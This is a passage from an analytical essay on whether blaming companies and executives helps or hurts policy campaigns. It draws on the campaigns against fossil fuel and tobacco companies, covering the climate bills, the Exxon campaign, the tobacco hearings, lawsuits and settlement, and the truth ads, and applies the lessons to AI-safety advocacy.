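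n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.53 × 0.47) ÷ 0.03²

This comes to about 4,350 people in each group, or about 13,000 across the three versions. If *UK Compass* had used its whole sample for this experiment, it would have had about 925 people per group and could have reliably detected only differences of 6.5 points or more.

The formula for sample size divides by the square of the difference, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Testing whether a message works differently on different parties also takes a very large sample. If the sample is half Republican and half Democratic, and naming Altman moves one party 3 points more than the other, researchers comparing two messages would need about 8,700 people from each party for each message, or around 35,000 in all, to detect the difference. Most claims that a villain unites or divides the parties are based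 on far smaller samples.

Researchers can save money with a more sensitive measure, such as the seven-point scale that Menon and colleagues used. Higher baseline support also helps a little. If 85 percent already support the rule, about 2,000 people per group would be enough to detect a rise to 88 percent. But at that level a campaign has little support left to win and needs its supporters to act. Diffusion found that 57 percent of its most anxious voter type had signed a petition in the past year, while about half of its most optimistic type had taken no political action.

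An experiment on blame could also measure this by offering every participant a real petition for audits after they read their message and counting who signed. It would still measure the effect of a single reading, whereas evaluations of anti-tobacco advertising have covered campaigns that ran for years.

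## Does blame narrow the coalition? The campaigns against fossil fuel companies

A survey experiment measures what people think after reading one paragraph, but coalitions form and break up over years. The American climate movement offers a longer test because it has tried both partnership and blame. From 2007 to 2010, its best-funded groups worked with oil companies and electric utilities to try to pass a climate law. When that failed, much of the movement turned to blaming oil companies, and sometimes the people who owned or ran them.

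The campaigns against fossil fuel companies are an imperfect test because most Republicans in Congress had already turned against climate laws before the campaigns began blaming the companies. A later loss of Republican support could have had other causes.

### Partnership, 2007 to 2010

In January 2007 a group of large companies and environmental organizations launched the US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). They wanted Congress to adopt cap and trade, in which the government limits total emissions, gradually lowers the limit, and lets companies buy and sell permits to pollute. By the end of 2008 it had 32 members (Bartosiewicz and Miley, *The Too Polite Revolution*, 2013), including the Environmental Defense Fund, the Natural Resources Defense Council, electric utilities, oil refiners, carmakers and chemical companies.

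The companies joined because they thought a law was coming and wanted to help write it. They also wanted to stop the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) from regulating greenhouse gases on its own authority. Democrats from coal and oil states reliably opposed limits on carbon, and the environmental groups expected their business partners to win Republican votes to make up for the ones they lost, as Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013) explains.

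This was a reasonable hope in 2007. A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, had signed a similar scheme for acid rain pollution in 1990, and Senator John McCain had sponsored carbon bills with the Democrat Joe Lieberman. But support for those bills had already fallen from 43 votes in 2003 to 38 in 2005.

In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill by 219 votes to 212. Eight Republicans voted for it and 44 Democrats voted against it. Eight Republican votes were few after two years of cooperation with business, but the bill would have failed without them.

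The Senate never voted on the bill. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican who had been negotiating a compromise, pulled out in April 2010. McCain, who faced a primary challenge from a right-wing radio host, had also dropped the cause. In July the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up because he was far short of the 60 votes needed to end debate and no Republican would support any version.

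The partnership also lost the National Wildlife Federation in early 2009 and BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar in February 2010. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth had never liked the bargain. In the spring of 2010 they and the Sierra Club were angry that Senate negotiators were willing to give up the EPA's power over greenhouse gases. Working with oil companies therefore also narrowed the coalition, since it drove away the left of the environmental movement without winning over the right.

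### Why the bill died

People who wanted the bill to pass have offered several explanations:

- **Bad timing.** Unemployment was rising, and President Obama put health care first.
- **Money.** In the two years before Obama took office, electric utilities and oil and gas companies spent nearly $492 million on lobbying, against about $35 million for the environmental groups. The first figure exaggerates the opposition, because some of those companies belonged to the partnership.
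- **A hidden price.** This is the view of Carbon Tax Center's *Cap and trade post mortems overlook fatal flaw of hide the price* (2013). Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Susan Collins, a Republican, had a simpler bill that would have made polluters bid for permits, but the Senate never voted on that either.
- **No popular support.** Bartosiewicz and Miley found that a small group of insiders had negotiated the plan with little involvement from local activists, and started their Senate campaign too late.

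The political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013), in *Naming the Problem*, tested some of these explanations by comparing the climate bill with Obama's health care law, which Congress passed in March 2010 despite the same recession and Tea Party protests. The health care law's supporters had Health Care for America Now, a national network that included unions and consumer groups and could answer the protesters. The climate campaigners were only beginning to build something similar when the Senate took up their bill.

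Skocpol uses the comparison to argue for better organizing, but it also bears on blame. Health Care for America Now attacked insurance companies with the slogan "If the insurance companies win, you lose," while the White House made a deal with the drug manufacturers. Blaming one industry while bargaining with another didn't create a broad coalition, since no Republican voted for the final law, but it may have helped keep Democrats together, which was enough to pass it. The comparison is less useful for understanding senators from coal states, who had a local industry to protect.

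### Exxon, the Kochs and the oil executives

In 2012 Bill McKibben, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, wrote in Rolling Stone that "movements require enemies" and proposed the fossil fuel industry. Saul Alinsky would have agreed that a movement needs an enemy, but he would have chosen a person instead of an industry. McKibben urged universities, churches and pension funds to divest, or sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. By 2023 campaigners counted about 1,600 institutions that had made some commitment to divest. Selling shares does not take money from the companies, because somebody else buys them. The main purpose was to make the industry disreputable. Republican politicians responded by defending the industry. In 2021 Texas restricted state business with financial firms that it judged to be boycotting energy companies.

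Also in 2012, about two dozen academics, advocates and lawyers met to see what climate campaigners could learn from the lawsuits against tobacco companies. According to the Breakthrough Institute, they agreed to combine legal action, meant partly to obtain internal documents, with a story that would create public outrage. In 2015 Inside Climate News reported that Exxon's scientists had begun warning its managers about global warming in 1977, and the slogan "Exxon Knew" followed.

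The slogan named a company, which turned out to be practical because the company's leaders changed. Lee Raymond, the executive campaigners could most easily quote, said in 1997 that the evidence for human influence on the climate was inconclusive, but he had retired a decade before the campaign began. His successor, Rex Tillerson, left in 2017 to become Donald Trump's secretary of state, and the campaign continued against the company under Darren Woods.

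Other attacks were personal. The brothers Charles and David Koch owned most of Koch Industries, a conglomerate with oil refineries, and funded Americans for Prosperity, which campaigned against climate laws. Skocpol notes that after the cap-and-trade bill failed, the Sierra Club's advertisements targeted the Kochs as well as coal and oil companies. In 2014 Harry Reid attacked the brothers repeatedly on the Senate floor, and Democratic candidates campaigned against them.

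Gamson's test for a target is whether it can affect the larger cause of a problem, and the Kochs met it better than most. By the end of 2012, all the Republican leaders in the House had signed the Americans for Prosperity pledge to oppose any climate tax. But Democrats lost nine Senate seats in 2014, and polling that spring suggested about half of voters had never heard of the brothers. Most of those losses had other causes, including Obama's unpopularity, but the attacks on the Kochs evidently didn't prevent them. Republican opposition to climate laws did not weaken after David Koch died in 2019.

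The movement came closest to confronting chief executives directly on 28 October 2021, when the House Oversight Committee questioned the heads of ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP America and Shell Oil by video. Democrats modeled the hearing on the 1994 session at which tobacco executives testified about nicotine. ExxonMobil's chief executive, Darren Woods, denied that the company had misled the public. The committee's chair, Carolyn Maloney, asked the executives to promise not to spend money against efforts to reduce emissions, and none did.

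Republicans on the committee treated the hearing as an attack on oil workers. They brought a welder who had lost his job when President Biden canceled the Keystone XL pipeline, and blamed Biden for high fuel prices. Maloney subpoenaed the companies, and her committee published some of their documents. The investigation ended after Republicans won control of the House in 2022, and it did not lead to any new law.

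Some people kept trying to work with Exxon throughout these attacks. In 2017, two former Republican secretaries of state, James Baker and George Shultz, proposed a carbon tax that would return its proceeds to households. Exxon, BP and Shell joined their group, the Climate Leadership Council. The original plan would also have protected companies from climate lawsuits, so the blame gave them something to bargain for.

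Then in 2021 Greenpeace activists secretly recorded an Exxon lobbyist, who said the company supported a carbon tax partly because it would never pass. Exxon disowned his comments, but the council suspended its membership. Being blamed had not kept Exxon from joining the council, but campaigners still had no way to know whether its support was sincere. It is similarly difficult to know whether OpenAI's support for federal safety rules is sincere.

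### Making the companies pay

The blame campaign had more success in the states. In 2024 Vermont and then New York passed "climate superfund" laws, named after a federal program that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic waste. Under these laws, the biggest fossil fuel companies would pay for some of the damage from climate change. New York planned to collect $75 billion over 25 years.

Vermont passed its law with some Republican support after severe floods in 2023. The state Senate approved the bill 26 to 3, a margin that required Republican votes, and the Republican governor, Phil Scott, let it become law without his signature. Legislators could want money to repair flood damage whatever they thought of Exxon. The politics were more partisan elsewhere. Attorneys general from 22 Republican-led states joined fossil fuel companies in suing New York. One of them, JB McCuskey of West Virginia,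 called the lawsuit a fight against "liberal states", as CT Mirror's *Judge blocks NY 'climate Superfund' law in closely watched case* (2026) reported.

These laws charge companies, not executives, and they don't require proof that anyone lied. New York's covers companies responsible for more than a billion tons of emissions. The story about what Exxon knew still helped campaigners argue that the charge was fair.

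So far the laws have done badly in court:

- On 31 August 2026 a federal judge, Brenda Sannes, blocked New York's law because the federal Clean Air Act preempts it. It was the first such ruling, and Jones Day's *Federal Court Holds New York's Climate Superfund Law Preempted by CAA* (2026) explains that the judge found the charge "nearly identical" to claims that New York City had already lost against Chevron.
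- A second federal judge ruled against the law in September, in a case that the Trump administration had brought (Law360's *NY's Landmark Climate Change Superfund Blocked Again*).
- New York is appealing both rulings, according to *New York appeals climate Superfund rulings* (2026).
- Vermont's law is still waiting for a decision. A judge heard arguments in March 2026 and promised to rule as soon as possible (WTOP's *Vermont defends its landmark climate superfund law against Trump administration lawsuit* (2026)).

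Legislators in at least twelve other states proposed similar bills in 2026, but none had advanced by September. Experts told CT Mirror that some were probably waiting for the courts.

Blame didn't cause these defeats. Sannes ruled on whether a state may charge companies for emissions at all, so New York would have had the same problem if nobody had criticized Exxon. State AI laws could also run into this problem if Congress passes a federal law that preempts them, whether or not their sponsors criticize Sam Altman.

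Lawsuits over deception may fare better, because they concern what a company said. In 2018 the city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and the Canadian oil company Suncor for damage from climate change. No executive is a defendant. The Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, helped represent the plaintiffs on the ground that people should pay for damage they do to others' property. Attacks on billionaires might not attract that kind of ally.

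The Supreme Court heard the companies' attempt to stop Boulder's case on 5 October 2026. Boulder's lawyer said the case was about deception, and Justice Elena Kagan saw a similarity to litigation against tobacco and opioid manufacturers. Justice Brett Kavanaugh thought Boulder faced a "wall of precedents" against states policing pollution from elsewhere (Drugmand, 2026, *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*). The Court had not ruled by early December. It could send the case back without deciding the main question, or split 4–4 because Justice Samuel Alito has recused himself.

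*Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies* (Kusnetz, 2026) reports that more than two dozen similar claims could depend on the result of Boulder's case. Republicans in Congress have introduced bills to protect fossil fuel companies from such lawsuits, so the companies might escape liability even if Boulder wins.

### Did blame cause the party gap?

Republicans and Democrats have disagreed about Exxon since the campaign against it began, and it's tempting to conclude that the campaign divided them. The dates don't support that. Skocpol used the scorecards of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that rates members of Congress from 0 to 100 by how often they vote its way. She calculated the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican:

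| Year | Gap in points |
|---|---|
| 1970 | 24 |
| 1980 | 13.5 |
| 1990 | 29 |
| 2000 | 63.5 |
| 2010 | 73.5 |

The gap more than doubled in the 1990s, long before the "Exxon Knew" campaign. It kept growing while the most influential environmental groups were partnering with business. The scorecard is an imperfect measure because the League chooses which votes to count, and it included more votes on climate change after 1990. But changes in which votes it counted are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

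Skocpol attributes the change mainly to Republican politicians, who moved well before their voters did. Conservative think tanks, some with money from the fossil fuel industry, published many books questioning environmental science. Antitax groups punished politicians who compromised, and from 2009 Tea Party activists defeated Republicans who had supported cap and trade.

Republican and Democratic voters both grew more worried about global warming until 2007. That February, the UN's climate panel published an alarming report and Al Gore's film about global warming won two Academy Awards. Fox News began to present the science as a hoax and Gore as a hypocrite, and Republican voters' doubts rose sharply. Skocpol can't prove that Fox changed their minds, but the timing is consistent with it. In this episode, the personal attacks came from opponents of climate rules. Gore was an easy target as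 a former Democratic vice president, and any politician who becomes closely identified with AI safety could be attacked in the same way.

The evidence rules out blame as the origin of the gap, but blame may still have widened it. The scorecard can't show whether it did, because Republicans were already voting against the League close to 90 percent of the time by the mid-2000s and their scores had little room to fall. In 2016 every House Republican who voted supported a resolution condemning a carbon tax. In 2018, three years into the Exxon campaign, six voted against a similar resolution. Six is a tiny number, and it doesn't show that blame attracted them, but the votes are hard to reconcile with the claim that attacking Exxon drove the last moderates away.

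Who does the blaming may matter more than whether anyone does. When seventeen attorneys general gathered in New York in March 2016 to support investigations of climate deception, sixteen were Democrats and the other was an independent. The Republican chairman of the House Science Committee responded by subpoenaing two of them and several environmental groups. Any Republican attorney general who agreed with them about Exxon would have had to cross party lines to say so. A Republican who distrusts OpenAI can say so much more easily as long as people like Steve Bannon and Marsha Blackburn are also criticizing AI companies.

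### A label with no villain in it

Campaigners can also alienate one party's voters without accusing anyone. The Green New Deal, a 2019 congressional resolution, combined climate measures with jobs and social programs. When researchers first asked about the idea in December 2018, 81 percent of registered voters supported it, including 57 percent of conservative Republicans. Within four months, more people had heard of it, mostly as a proposal from Democrats, and Republican support had fallen sharply.

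McConnell (2022), in *‘The Green New Deal’ as partisan cue*, tested whether the name "the Green New Deal" had become a partisan cue. She surveyed 1,203 people in rural parts of eleven western states in early 2021 and randomly divided them into three groups. The first group read about an unnamed policy to cut greenhouse gas emissions, add millions of jobs and pay for infrastructure. The second read the same description with the name added, and the third read the name and description after a sentence about drought, wildfire and heat waves in the West. Everyone rated the policy from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely supportive), with 4 as neutral.

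The name lowered the average rating by 0.64 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.41 to 0.86). McConnell reports this as a fall of 9.1 percentage points, which is 0.64 divided by seven. It means that people rated the policy lower, not that 9.1 percent of them stopped supporting it. The average ratings by party were:

| Party | Without the name | With the name |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 6.2 | 6.0 |
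| Republicans | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Neither, or no answer | 4.3 | 3.6 |

Republicans reacted most strongly, but they already opposed the policy. The change among people in neither party may matter more for a coalition, because their average moved from slightly supportive to slightly opposed. That group was small, so the estimate is rough. The difference among Democrats could have been due to chance.

The sentence about local damage gave people a reason to care about the subject, but it did little to restore support once they connected the name with the other party. Support still fell by 0.53 points, and the difference from the version without the sentence was not statistically significant.

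Fewer than 1% of the people McConnell tried to reach completed the survey, so the ratings may not represent the rural West. The comparison between groups is more reliable because she assigned the versions at random.

McConnell's experiment tested the slogan "Green New Deal," which names a policy and accuses nobody, so it did not measure the effect of blame. Her result does weaken the assumption that a campaign can keep the support of both parties just by not casting anyone as a villain. It also suggests that if a name as divisive as Elon Musk's became attached to an AI bill, warnings about AI's dangers might not win back the people the name put off.

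### The law that blamed no one

In 2022 Congress finally passed a large climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act, which relied mainly on tax credits. Companies received them for building wind farms, solar plants and battery factories, and households received them for buying electric cars. The law's only notable penalty on the oil industry was a fee on leaks of methane, a powerful greenhouse gas.

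Joe Manchin, a Democratic senator from the coal state of West Virginia, held the deciding vote. In 2021 activists gave the name "ExxonPlan" to a bipartisan infrastructure package he had helped negotiate, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez accused him of holding weekly "huddles" with Exxon. That December he ended talks on a much larger climate and social spending bill, and reportedly resented a White House statement that had singled him out by name. Personal blame may have delayed a deal, but seven months later he agreed to the Inflation Reduction Act, which he had negotiated himself.

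Avoiding blame did not win the law any Republican votes in either chamber. The infrastructure package, by contrast, had won the votes of nineteen Republican senators while activists were still calling it Exxon's plan.

The law's supporters expected the subsidies to win Republican support, because most of the new factories were going to Republican districts. In March 2025, 21 House Republicans did sign a letter asking their leaders to protect the energy tax credits. But when Trump's budget bill reached a final vote that July, nearly all of them supported it. The bill ended the credits for electric cars that September and those for home improvements at the end of the year. It also gave wind and solar developers a short deadline to start construction or lose their credits, and delayed the methane fee until 2034.

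Congress therefore got rid of payments and a penalty in the same bill, which makes it hard to argue that a law lasts longer if its sponsors avoid naming a villain. Having defenders in the party in power who care enough to vote against their leaders seems to matter more. Congress kept the credits for nuclear power, which Republicans had long supported. It also kept the credit for capturing carbon dioxide and raised its value for companies that pump the gas underground to produce more oil.

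## Does blame help laws pass and last? The campaigns against tobacco companies

American tobacco control is a better test of blame than climate politics, because its campaigners eventually got most of what they wanted. Between 1994 and 2009 they blamed seven chief executives, then particular companies, then the whole industry, and ended up with a national settlement and a federal law that are both still in force. The comparison with AI is limited because cigarettes were already killing more than 400,000 Americans a year.

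| Date | Event | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1994 | Seven chief executives testify to Congress | Seven people | A perjury investigation, but no law |
| From May 1994 | Secret company papers leak | One firm, Brown & Williamson | Evidence for lawsuits |
| 1994 to 1998 | States sue over smokers' medical bills | The main firms | Settlements |
| June 1997 | Negotiators propose a national deal | The industry | Congress has to approve it |
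| June 1998 | The McCain bill reaches the Senate | The industry | It fails |
| November 1998 | 46 states sign the Master Settlement Agreement | Four firms, later more than 50 | Still in force |
| March 2000 | The Supreme Court rules on federal regulation | Nobody | The regulator loses |
| June 2009 | Congress passes the Tobacco Control Act | The industry, with its biggest firm in favor | Still in force |

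### Seven men under oath

On 14 April 1994 the heads of the seven largest American tobacco companies testified together before Congress for the first time. Henry Waxman, the California Democrat who chaired the House subcommittee on health, opened by comparing the daily deaths from smoking to two full jumbo jets crashing. He wanted companies "and their senior executives" to answer to Congress and the public, according to the transcript in Frontline's *Nicotine and Tobacco*.

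Representative Ron Wyden then asked each man in turn whether he believed that nicotine was not addictive. According to the answers reproduced by Truth or Fiction, six said they believed it was not, and James Johnston of R.J. Reynolds said that cigarettes did not meet "the classic definition of addiction" because they don't intoxicate anyone. Andrew Tisch of Lorillard also said the data had not convinced him that smoking causes death, the Los Angeles Times reported the next day in *Cigarette Chiefs Steadfastly Deny Smoking Kills* (1994).

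Within weeks, members of Congress and journalists had papers that a former paralegal, Merrell Williams, had secretly copied from Brown & Williamson's lawyers. In a 1963 memo, a senior executive had written that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug".

The Justice Department investigated whether the seven executives had committed perjury. By the summer of 1996 all of them had left the industry. In September 1999 the department dropped its criminal investigation of the tobacco companies, which had lasted five years and produced one misdemeanor conviction, of a small Californian firm (Los Angeles Times' *Cigarette Makers Denounce Suit as Official Hypocrisy* (1999)). Prosecutors never charged any of the seven. The executives had testified about what they believed, so proving perjury would have required showing that they believed something else, which is hard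 to do.

The hearing didn't produce a law either. Republicans won the House that November, and Waxman lost his chairmanship. Thomas Bliley, a Virginia Republican who had defended the companies at the hearing, took over the full committee.

The history of the seven companies supports the argument that replacing a chief executive changes little. Most of the new chief executives kept up the old denials. In January 1998, five chief executives conceded to the House that nicotine was addictive under current definitions of the word, but by then most states were suing their companies and one rival had already admitted it.

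### What the denials added

Tobacco control was already doing well before tobacco executives testified under oath in April 1994. California had been running advertisements critical of the industry since 1990, and the share of adults there who smoked fell from 22.7 percent in 1989 to 18 percent in 1993, about twice the national rate of decline, according to the National Academies. *Sharp Criticism Puts Tobacco Industry on the Political Ropes*, published in The Christian Science Monitor that April, reported that governments were collecting more than $13 billion a year in cigarette taxes and banning smoking in more and more public places. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, had announced that it might have the power to regulate cigarettes as drugs. Lawyers in Mississippi were preparing the first state lawsuit against the tobacco companies, which they filed in May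 1994.

Therefore, the hearing can't be credited with the smoke-free laws, the FDA's interest or the lawsuits, but it probably made the leaked papers more damaging. A 1963 memo would have embarrassed Brown & Williamson anyway, but after the hearing, newspapers could print it next to a sworn denial by the company's chief executive, Thomas Sandefur.

Sandefur's televised testimony also helped turn an insider against the company. Jeffrey Wigand, Brown & Williamson's former head of research, later said that watching it had infuriated him, and by early 1996 he was publicly accusing Sandefur of lying (Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Firm Chief Lied, Scientist Says*). Geoffrey Miller hopes that shame will drive AI employees to blow the whistle. Wigand did blow the whistle, but the company had already fired him, and his old boss's dishonesty had moved him, not any campaign.

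Campaigners also got footage of the executives' denials. In late 1994, California's health department broadcast a commercial that showed the denials one after another and ended with an announcer asking, "Do they think we're stupid?" R.J. Reynolds threatened to sue, and the state withdrew the commercial within months, according to *If They Lied, Prosecute* in the Los Angeles Times.

All of this depended on the executives denying something that their own files confirmed. The oil executives who faced a similar hearing in 2021 did not contradict their files so plainly, and AI executives who themselves warn about the danger are even less likely to.

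### The states sue the companies

Smokers had sued tobacco companies for decades without collecting any damages, because the companies persuaded juries that smoking was a personal choice. Weinstein and Nelson (1996), in *Untested Theory Becoming Tobacco Firms’ Top Threat*, credit four old friends from law school in Mississippi with a way around this defense. The state could sue to recover what it spent treating poor smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance program, and the companies could not argue that the state had chosen to smoke.

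By February 1996 five states were suing, and by 1998 nearly all were. Damages on this scale could only come from a company, and the lawyers sued companies and their trade groups but did not sue the chief executives.

Suing several firms at once also gave each of them a reason to settle before the others. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, settled in March 1997. Its chief admitted that cigarettes were addictive, which directly contradicted the 1994 testimony, and Wyden, by then a senator, demanded new hearings (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Senator Wyden and AMA Join Tobacco-Free Kids*). A campaign that had blamed only "Big Tobacco" would have had less to offer Liggett for settling.

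### The deal that split the movement

On 3 April 1997 Geoffrey Bible of Philip Morris and Steven Goldstone of RJR Nabisco, which owned R.J. Reynolds, met state attorneys general and trial lawyers in secret at a hotel in Virginia. Neither man had testified in 1994. Matthew Myers, general counsel of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids, was the only anti-smoking campaigner there.

By June they had a deal. The companies would pay $368 billion over 25 years and accept FDA regulation and limits on their advertising. Publishers Weekly's *The People vs. Big Tobacco* (1997) lists the legal protections they wanted in return, which included an end to almost all existing suits, a ban on future class actions and a limit on what any one person could collect. Only Congress could impose those limits on people who hadn't taken part in the negotiations, so the deal needed a law.

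The movement split over whether to accept. Michael Pertschuk, a former chairman of the Federal Trade Commission who had worked on tobacco since the 1960s, described the dispute in *Smoke in Their Eyes* (2001). He sided with Myers, who thought he had a once-in-a-lifetime chance to win reforms that decades of campaigning had failed to get.

Washington Monthly's *What Were They Smoking* (2001), a review of the book, describes two kinds of opponents of the deal. Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, led people who thought the deal was a trick and wanted to bankrupt the companies. They trusted local and state governments more than Washington, where they expected lobbyists to weaken any reform. C. Everett Koop, a former surgeon general, and David Kessler, a former head of the FDA, wanted a federal law with tougher rules and higher taxes than the companies had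 agreed to. Two rival coalitions formed: ENACT, which included Myers's group, and Save Lives, Not Tobacco.

Some campaigners then applied Alinsky's rule to Myers, a fellow campaigner. A group connected to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader picketed Myers's office and handed out "wanted" posters with pictures of Myers and his colleague Bill Novelli, accusing them of selling out the public's health. The group also falsely suggested that Myers's center stood to make millions from administering the settlement, and the claim kept circulating even after the center pledged to refuse any such money.

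Myers had made himself easy to suspect by attending the first meeting without telling his allies. Shatenstein, in a review also titled *Smoke in their eyes*, thinks the main failing of Pertschuk's book is that it never faces up to this decision. The center was new, and people who felt betrayed by it would not follow it afterwards. Shatenstein also notes that Pertschuk interviewed nearly all the leading figures except Glantz, the villain of the book.

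The televised denials made the deal harder to sell. At the Senate's first formal hearing on it, in the summer of 1997, the Republican chairman, Orrin Hatch, said he would have to bring in tobacco executives to admit that they knew nicotine was addictive (Los Angeles Times' *Tobacco Deal Caught in Snag*). Such an admission would have given everyone suing the companies evidence they could use. A Los Angeles Times editorial objected even to a confession, arguing that Congress had no business bargaining away a crime. The senators' anger was reasonable, but the seven executives who had made the denials three years earlier had all left their companies, and the companies were now offering to accept more regulation than Congress had ever imposed.

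Senator John McCain, an Arizona Republican, took charge of the bill. His committee approved it by 19 votes to 1 on 1 April 1998, according to Publishers Weekly's review of Pertschuk. By then the price had risen to about $516 billion. The companies had dropped their demand for broad immunity and were asking for a predictable annual limit on what they would pay in judgments. A week after the vote they withdrew their support, and spent roughly $40 million on advertising that described the bill as a tax increase. In June, 57 senators voted to end debate, short of the 60 needed.

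Pertschuk blames the industry's lobbying, but he thinks the "killing blows" came from the leaders of his own movement. News On 6's *Justice sues tobacco companies to recover billions*, a report from the following year, says that Republicans in Congress blocked the bill. The votes fit this simpler account better, because almost all the senators who voted against ending debate were Republicans, and Glantz had no influence over them.

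Pertschuk's argument also assumes that if the whole movement had accepted some legal protection, the companies would have stayed, and that without their advertising a few more Republicans would have voted yes. This is possible, but many senators disliked the protection for reasons of their own, and in May they had voted to remove the yearly limit from the bill. A bill that passed the Senate would still have gone to a House whose leaders wanted something much smaller.

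Later events favored those who had refused the 1997 deal. Minnesota, which had stayed out of the deal, took the companies to trial, settled in May 1998 for more than $6 billion, and forced them to open an archive of millions of documents. The federal law that Congress finally passed in 2009 gave the FDA its powers and gave the companies no protection from lawsuits, so Glantz's side got the regulation without conceding that protection. But it took eleven more years, and Myers's side could fairly ask how many teenagers started smoking in the meantime. Nobody can reliably estimate the number, because it depends on how aggressively the FDA would have used its powers.

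AI campaigners have a similar choice to make about the FRONTIER Act, because of its preemption clause.

### A settlement with a clause against personal attacks

After the tobacco bill failed in Congress, the attorneys general resumed negotiating with the companies. On 23 November 1998, 46 states and the four largest manufacturers signed the Master Settlement Agreement. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled on their own. The companies promised the 46 states at least $206 billion over the first 25 years, which brought the total for all fifty states to about $246 billion.

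The agreement bans tobacco billboards, cartoons in cigarette advertising, and brand names on merchandise, among other things (Truth Initiative's *Master Settlement Agreement*). It closed the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying arm. Citizens kept the right to bring their own lawsuits, but the agreement left out FDA regulation, the main thing Myers had hoped to get.

These limits, including the billboard ban, have lasted largely because the companies agreed to them in a contract. When Massachusetts tried to restrict tobacco advertising by regulation, Lorillard and other companies challenged the rules, and the Supreme Court struck most of them down in 2001. By October 2018, more than fifty manufacturers had joined the settlement, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019).

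The settlement also paid for a new charity, the American Legacy Foundation, to discourage young people from smoking, but barred its advertising from making any "personal attack on, or vilification of" a person or company (FindLaw, *American Legacy Foundation v. Lorillard Tobacco Company*). The companies negotiated this restriction even as they agreed to pay hundreds of billions of dollars, so their executives evidently minded being attacked. That doesn't prove the attacks were useful, since people also dislike insults that do them no harm.

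Lorillard sued in February 2002 over the foundation's commercials, including a radio spot in which a caller offered to sell the company dog urine as a source of one of the chemicals in cigarettes. The case ended in July 2006, when Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that none of the advertisements broke the clause (FindLaw's *Lorillard Tobacco Co. v. Am. Legacy Found* (2006)). So an advertiser could mock a named company quite harshly without vilifying it. The payments that funded the campaign had stopped in 2003, however, three years before the ruling (Chief Marketer's *‘Truth’ Campaign Wins Court Appeal*).

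The states had more freedom in spending their own share. The agreement mentions reducing smoking but doesn't require them to spend anything on it, as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids points out. When a member of the North Dakota Legislature asked whether the money could go toward a dike in Grand Forks, Heidi Heitkamp, the state's attorney general, told him it could go toward anything. The federal Government Accountability Office found that between 2000 and 2005 the states put about 30 percent of the money into health care, 23 percent into gaps in their budgets, and less than 4 percent into tobacco control.

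The payments also gave the states a reason to want the companies to survive. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about light cigarettes, and to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next payment to the states. Attorneys general from across the country, whose offices had sued Philip Morris a few years earlier, asked the court to reduce the bond, and the judge did. If AI companies paid into a public fund, as some campaigners want, the fund's beneficiaries would probably also come to want those companies to survive.

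### Teaching teenagers to distrust an industry

The foundation's campaign used industry denormalization, a tobacco-control strategy that teaches the public to see the industry as deceptive and its conduct as abnormal. It has produced the best evidence on whether blaming a target changes people over several years. But that evidence is about whether teenagers smoke, not whether voters want a law.

Florida started first, in 1998, with money from its own settlement. Its "truth" commercials showed teenagers confronting tobacco companies. *Changes in Youth Cigarette Use* (Dietz, Westphal and colleagues, 2010) used eight telephone surveys of about 1,800 people aged 12 to 17, six during the campaign and two afterward. The share who had smoked in the past month fell by 31 percent between September 1998 and May 2001.

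Florida's legislators meanwhile cut the program's budget from $78 million to $38.7 million, then to $7.1 million, and by 2003 to $1 million. Smoking kept falling until 2004, but more slowly. Between 2004 and 2006 it rose by 21 percent among those aged 16 and over. Dietz and colleagues conclude that ending the campaign stopped its benefits and may have reversed them.

The evidence for the rise is weaker than it sounds. The result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, and only because the researchers tested for a change in one direction. The study also has no comparison state, and teenage smoking was falling across the country while the campaign ran. The budget cuts are clear, though. The campaign was popular and blamed a hated industry, but its funding was safe for no more than two years. In November 2006 Florida's voters amended the state constitution to require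 spending on tobacco prevention every year, and that funding has proved much harder to cut.

The American Legacy Foundation took the idea national in February 2000. In its best-known commercial, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to show how many people died from smoking each day. The commercial targeted the company and, through it, the whole industry. It did not present any chief executive as the villain, though the campaign's website quotes the 1994 testimony.

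Researchers could evaluate the national campaign because some television markets got far more of it than others. They measured the difference in gross rating points, the percentage of the audience that sees a commercial multiplied by the number of times they see it. For example, a commercial that half of all teenagers see four times has 200 points.

Farrelly, Davis and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking*, matched these points to annual surveys of about 50,000 students from 1997 to 2002. Smoking among students fell from 25.3 percent in 1999 to 18.0 percent in 2002. The researchers estimate that it would have fallen only to 19.6 percent without the campaign. By that estimate, the campaign accounts for 1.6 of the 7.3 percentage points, or about 22 percent of the drop. CrimeSolutions, a federal website that rates prevention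 programs, translates this into roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

The same group followed individuals in Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009), *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, using annual interviews with 8,904 people who were aged 12 to 17 in 1997. Every extra 10,000 rating points, or about a hundred viewings of the ads per person, was associated with a 20 percent lower risk of starting to smoke. On this estimate, the campaign had kept about 450,000 adolescents from trying cigarettes by 2004.

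Neither study is a randomized experiment. The markets that got fewer commercials were often rural, and rural teenagers smoke more anyway. The companies also raised cigarette prices sharply when they signed the settlement, just before the campaign began. The researchers adjusted for prices, income and education, but they can't have accounted for every difference. Foundation staff also helped write the 2005 study.

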